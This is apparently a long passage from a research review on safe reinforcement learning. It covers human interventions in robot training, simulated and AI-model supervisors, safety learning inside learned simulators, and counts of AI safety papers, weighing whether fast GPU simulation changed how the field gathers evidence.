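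Some methods let a person take control of a robot and correct it. A program that simulates this person has to decide when to intervene and what to do. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm on three tasks and found that common assumptions about both decisions were wrong.

Real people intervened when the robot had stopped making progress. In one common model of human intervention, people step in when the robot's current action is bad, but the robot's actions just before real interventions were about as good as its actions at other times. On average, a person's corrective action left the robot needing about three times as many steps to finish as the best action would have. In 30% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from its goal.

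Teegavarapu and colleagues then had four people supervise six learning methods on two simulated tasks, and compared the methods' ranking with those from three simulated supervisors. The simulated supervisor that intervened when progress stalled produced the same ranking as the people. The one that reacted to bad actions made a method that imitates corrections look better than it did with people. The one that intervened at random gave better results for HIL-SERL, a method that failed to learn from real people within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps allowed.

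The successful supervisor was still a poor predictor of individual decisions. It caught 61% of the moments when people intervened, but people intervened at only 17.5% of the moments it flagged. A crude model of a person may therefore be good enough to rank methods, if someone has first collected human data to check it. The match on two tasks does not show that the same model would work for a robot moving among vases, where people might step in before an accident instead of waiting for progress to stall.

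### AI models as judges

An AI model doesn't need a known reward to label a clip, so it is more flexible than a scripted teacher. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a model that processes images and text to compare pictures of a robot at work. Its labels can be ambiguous. If one picture shows a better grip on an object and the other shows the object closer to its goal, the right label depends on which matters more.

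The paper measured the effect of wrong labels on a door-opening task by replacing the AI model with a program of known accuracy. The robot still learned when every label was wrong, because the labels were only hints and it also received the true reward for opening the door. That protection is missing when labels are the only source of information about what counts as harm.

AI judges can also be too expensive for large experiments. *SPEAR* (2026) trains robots on preferences from AI models instead of human judges, but when testing individual design choices, it replaced those models with a program that imitated their typical accuracy and how often they declined to answer.

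Results can depend heavily on which model plays the person. *HAS-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on jobs such as airline bookings and coding, with another AI model acting as the human user. On 60 tasks, the agent succeeded 15% of the time alone, 26.7% with GPT-4.1 as the user and 40% with DeepSeek-V3. The measured benefit of having a simulated user was more than twice as large with DeepSeek-V3 as with GPT-4.1. The comparison included no real users, so it can't show which figure is more realistic.

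In *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026), 12 social scientists reconstructed published studies and ran them with AI models as participants. They found this useful for trying out a study before recruiting people, but stressed that the results could not replace evidence from human participants.

RL researchers could divide the work in a similar way. In the 800-run comparison, 600 runs are for tuning and 200 are for the final results. Using simulated teachers for the tuning runs and people for the final ones would cut human labelling from 620 hours to about 156. But settings tuned for a simulated teacher may not suit people.

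### Where researchers still use people

Human feedback became a standard part of training large language models even though it takes people's time. In 2021, Lee and colleagues cited work that had used human preferences to train GPT-3 to summarise texts and books. A physics simulator can calculate how far a robot has walked, but not whether a summary is any good, so researchers had no substitute for human judgement that was as quick to run as a simulator. This is strong evidence that needing people is not enough on its own to make researchers abandon a method. The pressure to abandon such methods is probably greatest where a programmed reward is already available, as in most simulated robot tasks.

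Robots that learn from human corrections are another counterexample. HIL-SERL, introduced in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), trains a real robot arm while a person watches and takes over when necessary. An off-policy algorithm learns from these corrections and from earlier demonstrations. Teegavarapu and colleagues call its real-world results strong, although it did poorly in their own tests with small budgets.

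Q-OIL treats a correction as a hint about what to try rather than as the right answer. For three tasks on a real robot arm, it started from 10 to 20 demonstrations and trained for up to 10,000 steps, 50,000 times fewer than a CRAX run. Its success rates were 10 to 50 percentage points higher than those of the methods it was compared with, and it needed almost 30% less human effort.

Teegavarapu and colleagues also used Q-OIL to improve a pretrained robot model on two harder, two-armed tasks. The robot put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 50% of attempts, compared with none for the best rival method, and poured coffee beans from a test tube in 70%, compared with 30%. A person controlled the robot for 18% of the training steps on the first task and 11% on the second. The total human time was higher, because the person also had to watch the remaining steps and reset the objects between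 attempts.

Researchers are still working to reduce this burden. *ReF-HIL* (2026) is designed to make each human correction more useful on five real-robot tasks, each starting with 20 human demonstrations. *UniIntervene++* (2026) trains a second agent to decide when to take over, what to do and when to hand back control, with a person as backup. The second agent resembles the Blocker of 2017 but keeps learning alongside the robot.

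### Learning safety inside a learned simulator

Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, combined human judgement with a simulator learned from recordings. They tested their method, DROPJ, on a car-racing game that stood in for the real world:

1. A neural network learned to predict the game from 600 recorded episodes, most of them driven safely.
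2. A person drove inside this learned simulator for about five minutes, sometimes leaving the road on purpose.
3. The person compared 500 pairs of clips from those drives, first saying whether each clip was safe and then, if both were, which was better.
4. A reward model learned from the answers, and the car used it together with the learned simulator to plan its driving.

The safety answers change how far apart the reward model scores two clips. If both are safe, the preferred one gets a label of 0.75, which under Christiano and colleagues' formula corresponds to a gap of about 1.1 in total reward. If only one is safe, that clip gets a label of 1, and training keeps pushing the two rewards apart. With these labels, the car slowed down for bends and spent significantly less time on the grass than with plain preferences, though it usually covered less track.

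One person provided most of the feedback, and a second repeated part of the labelling. Kazantzidis and colleagues explain that they could not have used a simulated teacher, because the game's programmed reward does not apply to situations inside the learned simulator. The 500 comparisons took about 66 minutes.

The car never left the road during training, since all its training took place in the learned simulator. An ordinary RL agent spent about 50,000 steps on the grass while learning. But the recordings included some deliberately unsafe driving. The 66 minutes also exclude the time people spent making the recordings, which would be another five hours if each of the 600 episodes lasted about 30 seconds, as the drives in the learned simulator did.

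Faster computing can save some human time. An earlier method generated clips for a person to judge, using an optimisation procedure that took more than three minutes per clip. Its best-performing version needed 75 clips, so the person would have waited about four hours. Kazantzidis and colleagues avoided the wait by letting the person create the clips, but a faster computer would also have shortened it.

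They also tested how the person's mistakes affect DROPJ. It still worked well when they changed 60% of the answers about pairs in which both clips were safe. When they changed answers about pairs with an unsafe clip, it worked to some extent at an error rate of 10% but failed above 15%. A tired labeller who hurries through those pairs could therefore undo the safety benefit.

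## What counts of published papers show

If cheap simulation influences safety research, the share of papers that train and test in simulators should be growing, and the share that use real robots or human participants should be shrinking. Nobody seems to have counted safe RL papers this way or recorded how many report training violations. The closest count is for preference learning: *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* reports that fewer than half of 45 studies had used people other than their own authors. But several teams have classified larger bodies of safety research, and their results show roughly which methods and kinds of evidence are common.

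### A review of 383 papers

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed mainly peer-reviewed work on AI safety. On 1 November 2023 they searched two large databases for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They also followed citations from 11 influential papers. They kept 383 of almost 2,800 candidates and labelled each by the risks it addressed and its main type of method.

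Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh labeled 54 of 383 papers, about 14%, as addressing unsafe exploration. They report the share as 11.4% because they divide by the 475 risk labels they assigned, and a paper can have several labels. The label also covers agents that misbehave because of a badly specified reward, so fewer than 54 papers may have dealt with harm during learning.

Each paper has only one main type of method:

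| Main type of method | Papers | Share of 383 |
|---|---|---|
| Applied algorithms, such as robust classifiers | 115 | 30.0% |
| Simulated agents | 86 | 22.5% |
| Analysis frameworks, including benchmarks | 48 | 12.5% |
| Real-world testing | 7 | 1.8% |
| Six other types | 127 | 33.2% |

Papers on simulated agents outnumber papers on real-world testing by 12 to one. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh write that real-world testing of embodied AI systems, such as robots, "remains relatively limited". They add that this testing addresses safety concerns that designers of systems without bodies may overlook.

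The ratio fits the claim about cheap simulation, but the real gap is probably smaller. A paper on a policy trained in simulation and then tested on a robot could count only once. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also left out papers whose results applied to one narrow domain, which may have excluded some tests on particular machines.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's category of simulated agents also includes model-based methods for safe exploration and RL with human oversight. Cheap simulation is supposed to displace these methods, so a large number of simulation papers does not mean that researchers have stopped studying them. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also mapped which terms occur together in titles and abstracts, and found sample efficiency among the main concerns of safe RL. Researchers who saw no need to limit samples would have little reason to write about it.

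### Risks in reinforcement learning papers

*Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) maps 72 papers on risk-aware RL from January 2017 to August 2022 and identifies 178 risks that their agents faced. The most common approach, used in 18 papers, was to constrain the agent's behaviour. Many papers tested their methods on toy problems and grid worlds, and the field favoured finding a good policy in the long run over limiting violations during exploration.

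That preference did not match the risks in the papers. Of the 178 risks, 74 were irreversible and another 47 made the agent's goal impossible to reach. An agent that learns about such risks by trial and error may get only one attempt. According to the mapping, safer exploration could mitigate roughly half of the risks.

But 67 of the risks, spread over 36 papers, had no consequences outside the test environment. In those cases, a researcher who ignored violations during learning overlooked no real harm. The other 111 corresponded to a real-world threat, even when the test was a simple simulation.

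This is fairly direct evidence that harm during learning received less attention than harm by the finished policy, but the sample is small and most of the period predates Isaac Gym and Brax. Grid worlds also run quickly on an ordinary laptop, so their popularity cannot have depended on GPUs.

### How conference papers support their claims

Silva and Oduro (2026) made a much larger count in *Whose Safety?*, a study of whether AI safety research addresses harm to Black communities. They used a language model to classify 69,290 papers that ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics accepted between 2020 and 2025. The model identified 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers, then recorded the kinds of methods and evidence in each, allowing several per paper.

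| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internal workings | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Human studies | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |

About 24 of the safety papers used human studies and 17 used deployed systems. Safety researchers at these conferences rely on results that a program can score.

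The table does not separate simulated experiments from real-world ones, though. A program can score a robot in a real room just as it scores one in a simulator. The race car that Vignola and colleagues trained would probably count under automated metrics, because instruments measured the energy of its collisions, but a million simulated episodes of PPO-Lagrangian would count there too.

The model read only titles and abstracts, so it would have missed a robot trial or small user study described only in the body of a paper. To check the labels, Silva and Oduro had a second model classify a sample. The two models agreed 85% of the time on whether safety was central enough for a paper to count. Corrected for chance agreement, the score was 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The classification of papers at the edge of the safety category is therefore uncertain.

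### Papers outside the definition

Much safe RL, such as methods that stop a small robot from breaking vases, probably falls outside that category. Silva and Oduro defined safety as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable AI systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They chose this narrow definition because it resembles the one that leading AI companies use in their safety policies.

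A comparison with an earlier study shows how much the definition matters. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences. They used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 on safety or ethics. Their idea of safety was broader, and included robustness and formal verification. Silva and Oduro matched the two datasets and found 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety. Their own first screening put those papers in the following classes:

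| Class in Silva and Oduro's screening | Share of the 1,882 papers |
|---|---|
| General machine learning | 32.1% |
| Reliability and explanation | 31.0% |
| Safety | 27.3% |
| Ethics | 9.6% |

One team therefore classified nearly three quarters of the other's safety papers as something else. Silva and Oduro explain that the papers in the general class use safety vocabulary in another sense, and give "conservative reinforcement learning" as an example. This example shows that at least some RL papers with safety vocabulary are missing from the 2,182, but not how many of those are safe RL papers, because the phrase can refer to caution about unreliable estimates as well as caution about harm.

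Neither of the two recent conference counts has a category for safe exploration. Silva and Oduro sorted safety papers into 19 subdomains, including interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses 17 and counts 2,328 safety papers among 55,794 papers at three machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026. A paper on safe exploration would have to go under another category, such as multi-agent safety or scalable oversight, or not be counted as a safety paper.

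The two counts also differ on the years before GPU simulators spread, which matter most here. Silva and Oduro found that interpretability and related work made up 55.9% of safety papers in 2020, while the LessWrong post reports adversarial robustness as the largest area from 2020 to 2022. Both teams used models from the DeepSeek family and nearly identical top-level classes, but one count included only 34 safety papers from 2020 and the other only 26. Silva and Oduro also classed robustness in narrow image-recognition models as reliability. With so few papers, a handful of borderline classifications can greatly change the apparent makeup of safety research in those years.

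The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research output, is at the other extreme. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* counts any research on making AI systems work as intended in real conditions "with minimal adverse side effects". ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 such articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one American author. This was 21% of the world total, which implies roughly 56,000 articles worldwide. Most safe RL research would presumably qualify, but it would be a small part of that total.

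### Reinforcement learning's share of the field

The number of RL papers has grown mostly because AI conferences have grown, so the increase is weak evidence that faster simulators led to more RL research. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, extracted keywords from 80,814 papers at five conferences. RL papers rose from about 138 in 2017 to about 1,202 in 2025, while the total number of papers rose from 2,445 to 19,800. RL's share therefore rose only from 5.6% to 6.1%.

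Khanbayov and Kurban found no sudden surge in RL papers. If GPU simulation had greatly increased the number of these papers, growth might have sped up after 2021. Growth did speed up in 2024 and 2025, but they suggest that research on language models caused this, since developers now use RL to align those models and train them to reason. Some of the 1,202 papers therefore involve no robot or physics simulator.

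A stable total can hide changes within RL, and two of the keywords are relevant to the claim. Offline RL learns from recordings, without taking new steps in the environment, so cheaper simulation helps it little. Between 2023 and 2025, its yearly count never exceeded 1.6 times the 2022 figure, while the number of papers at the five conferences grew by a factor of 2.3. Its share of those papers was therefore at least 29% lower in 2025 than in 2022, as the claim implies. Papers with the keyword "world model", a learned model that predicts what an action will lead to, rose from 4 in 2023 to 40 in 2025. This is the opposite of what the claim implies for model-based methods, though some of those papers are about generating video.

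This sample and the other conference counts exclude robotics conferences, where researchers who test on real machines often publish. All of these counts may therefore understate how much work uses real robots.

### The order of events

GPU simulators for RL became widely available in 2021, with Isaac Gym and Brax. If these simulators explain a habit in safety research, the habit should have appeared or grown stronger after 2021 among researchers who used them.

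Safe RL researchers mostly did not use GPU simulators, and Tomilin and colleagues noted in June 2026 that they still relied on CPUs. Their paper lists 21 benchmarks, including CRAX, the GPU benchmark it introduces. Of the 13 without a focus on safety, eight run on GPUs. Of the seven earlier safety benchmarks, one runs on GPUs and another does so for a few of its tasks. Tomilin and colleagues had an interest in showing that the field lacked a GPU benchmark, but Lim and Yoo independently reported the same slow uptake.

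The age of the algorithms points the same way. Apart from ordinary PPO and a version that subtracts cost from reward, CRAX compares six methods. Their papers date from 2019 to 2022:

| Method | Year |
|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2019 |
| PPO-PID | 2020 |
| FOCOPS | 2020 |
| CRPO | 2021 |
| PPO-Sauté | 2022 |
| P3O | 2022 |

Benchmark designers usually pick well-known methods, which tend to be old, so the list is weak evidence of what researchers have invented since. It does show that researchers developed the standard on-policy safe RL methods while the field used CPUs. GPU speed can therefore directly explain little of the earlier pattern.

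About 65% of the risk labels that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh assigned to work since 2015 belong to papers from 2021 or later, so GPU simulators existed when most of that literature appeared. Publication dates alone therefore don't show whether cheap simulation affected these counts. The stronger evidence is that safe RL researchers had largely not adopted the simulators.

Fast simulation on CPUs remains a good candidate explanation. At Safety-Gymnasium's top speeds of 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second, a Safety Gym run of 10 million steps takes between eight minutes and an hour. A real robot acting 20 times a second would need almost six days, not counting repairs. Using a CPU simulator instead of the robot saves about 138 hours per run, and switching to a GPU saves at most one more hour. For runs of this length, most of the incentive to avoid real robots existed before GPU simulators did.

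Inherited baselines could also have kept the field close to PPO, whatever hardware researchers used. Safety Gym's five reference methods in 2019 were all on-policy, and researchers who wanted to compare results had a reason to build on them. Basing a new safety method on PPO takes less new code and lets reviewers see what the safety mechanism adds. GPU simulators may then have strengthened PPO's position indirectly, because researchers in ordinary RL kept improving code that safe RL could borrow, but no count measures the size of that effect.

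Any effect of GPU simulation on safe RL may not have appeared yet, because papers that use CRAX should mostly appear from 2027 onwards and every count here ends before then. A later count could test for an effect with the design that Aldighieri and Malpassi used for university computers, by comparing tasks that GPUs simulate quickly, such as walking, with tasks they still simulate slowly, such as handling fluids. Suppose the share of safe RL papers with real-robot tests falls from 20% to 12% for walking and from 20% to 18% for fluids. The two-point fall for fluids would suggest a general move away from real-robot tests. Faster simulation might explain the remaining six points for walking, provided that nothing else affected the two groups differently.

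### The move to language models

The biggest recent change in safety research involves language models and has little to do with robots. Khanbayov and Kurban found fewer than 340 papers a year with "language model" among their keywords up to 2022, then 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. The 2025 total was nearly a fifth of all papers at the five conferences. Safety research grew at the same time. In the LessWrong post's count, 95% of the safety papers since 2019 appeared in 2023 or later.

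A rapid increase in papers on one subject reduces the share of all other subjects, even if nobody stops working on them. Silva and Oduro write that agent foundations, the most theoretical part of safety research, "almost disappeared" as its share of safety papers fell from 17.6% in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. Those percentages correspond to 6 papers in 2020 and about 8 in 2025, a slight increase.

Safe exploration may have followed a similar pattern. If its share of safety papers fell after 2022, the most likely explanation would be the growth of language-model research, which was much larger than any change in RL. Some researchers probably also moved from robots to language models, which would reduce the number of safe-exploration papers as well as their share. None of these studies followed individual researchers, so we don't know how many moved.

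However, language models cannot explain the pattern in *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*. Its mapping ends in August 2022, before the surge, when constrained methods and simple simulated tests were already common.

### Scores a program can compute

Researchers may prefer automated scoring for reasons that also apply outside physics simulation. A program gives the same answer every time and needs no recruitment, ethics review or working robot. Silva and Oduro's figure of 93.8% comes mostly from research on neural networks that involves no simulated physics, so the preference is strong even where GPU simulators aren't used.

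In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) describe a similar gap in research on chatbots. They searched conference papers from 2022 to 2025 for keywords on different kinds of harm. In 2025, only about 10 of some 18,000 papers concerned threats to people's thinking or mental health. They found two papers on addiction to AI systems and none on deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop using. Harmful text and false statements received much more attention.

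Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that researchers favour harms that are easy to identify and problems where they can expect quick progress, partly because academic careers depend on publishing. Someone can detect an offensive sentence by reading it, but a loss of skill shows only when people use a system over a long period. Similarly, a robot simulator records a crash immediately, while a person has to notice a scratch in the floor. Their counts show the gap, but their explanation of it is a hypothesis, because they say that their list of causes rests heavily on their own perception.

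The ethics papers in Silva and Oduro's table show that the big conferences do not simply refuse human studies. About two thirds of these papers appeared at mainstream machine-learning and language conferences, though specialised ethics conferences may account for a disproportionate share of the human studies. Safety and ethics researchers may also have different skills. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of co-author collaborations were within one of the two communities. A safety researcher who has never worked with someone experienced in recruiting participants will find a human study harder to run, whatever a simulator costs.

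This explanation overlaps with the claim about cheap simulation, since a simulator is one way to get automatic scores. But if researchers use simulators mainly for automatic scoring, making simulators faster will change less than the claim implies, because slow simulators already provided those scores.

### Industry priorities

Chalkidis and Søgaard also blame commercial incentives. Companies have to obey laws on discrimination and illegal content and want customers to trust their products, so they work on the harms that threaten those goals. Academic researchers follow because companies have the most computing power, hire many of the best people and build the systems that academics want to study.

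Company papers are too few for direct authorship to explain the trend. In the LessWrong post's count, Google DeepMind appears on 107 safety papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51, which together make up at most about a tenth of the total. The share of papers linked to a wider list of safety organisations and funders fell from 5 of 9 in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026. Most of the growth came from researchers with no link that the count detected, though it missed some affiliations.

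Industry could still have a large influence through popular models and job prospects, which authorship counts would not detect. That influence would help explain why safety researchers turned to language models. It explains less about the choice between simulated and real robots, since companies that sell robots have strong reasons to care about real-world damage. Among industry incentives, NVIDIA's fits the claim best, because it sells the chips and develops the simulators.

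### The convenience of an expected cost

The remaining explanation is that the mathematics is convenient. Most safe RL limits a policy's expected total cost, an approach Tomilin and colleagues call the most widely adopted. The formalism is much older than deep RL, and the standard reference they cite is from 1999. Expected cost has the same form as expected reward, so software written for ordinary RL needs only small changes to handle it.

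Tomilin and colleagues mention several stricter alternatives. A chance constraint limits how often an episode may go over its cost limit:

$$\Pr\Big(\sum_t c_t > b\Big) \le \delta.$$

With $b = 0$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the robot may break something in at most one crossing in a thousand. An almost-sure constraint sets the permitted probability to zero, and a per-step constraint applies a limit at every moment. Both are closer to what most people mean by safety, but harder to fit into standard algorithms.

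The usual limit also applies only to the finished policy, which could explain why researchers neglect violations during training, however cheap or expensive simulation is. The timing fits this explanation, since constrained methods were already the most common kind in the 2017 to 2022 mapping. The limit's popularity then reinforces its use. Tomilin and colleagues say their benchmark could handle other kinds of constraint, but they used expected cost in their experiments "due to its popularity".

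Faster simulation might weaken the preference for expected cost. To show with 95% confidence that accidents happen in fewer than one crossing in a thousand, a researcher needs about 3,000 crossings in a row without an accident. At 1,000 steps each, that is 3 million steps, which would take a real robot about 42 hours and a simulator running at 620,000 steps per second about five seconds. Fast simulation therefore greatly helps researchers who want to study rare accidents by the finished policy, so it is unlikely to explain why the preference for expected cost continues.
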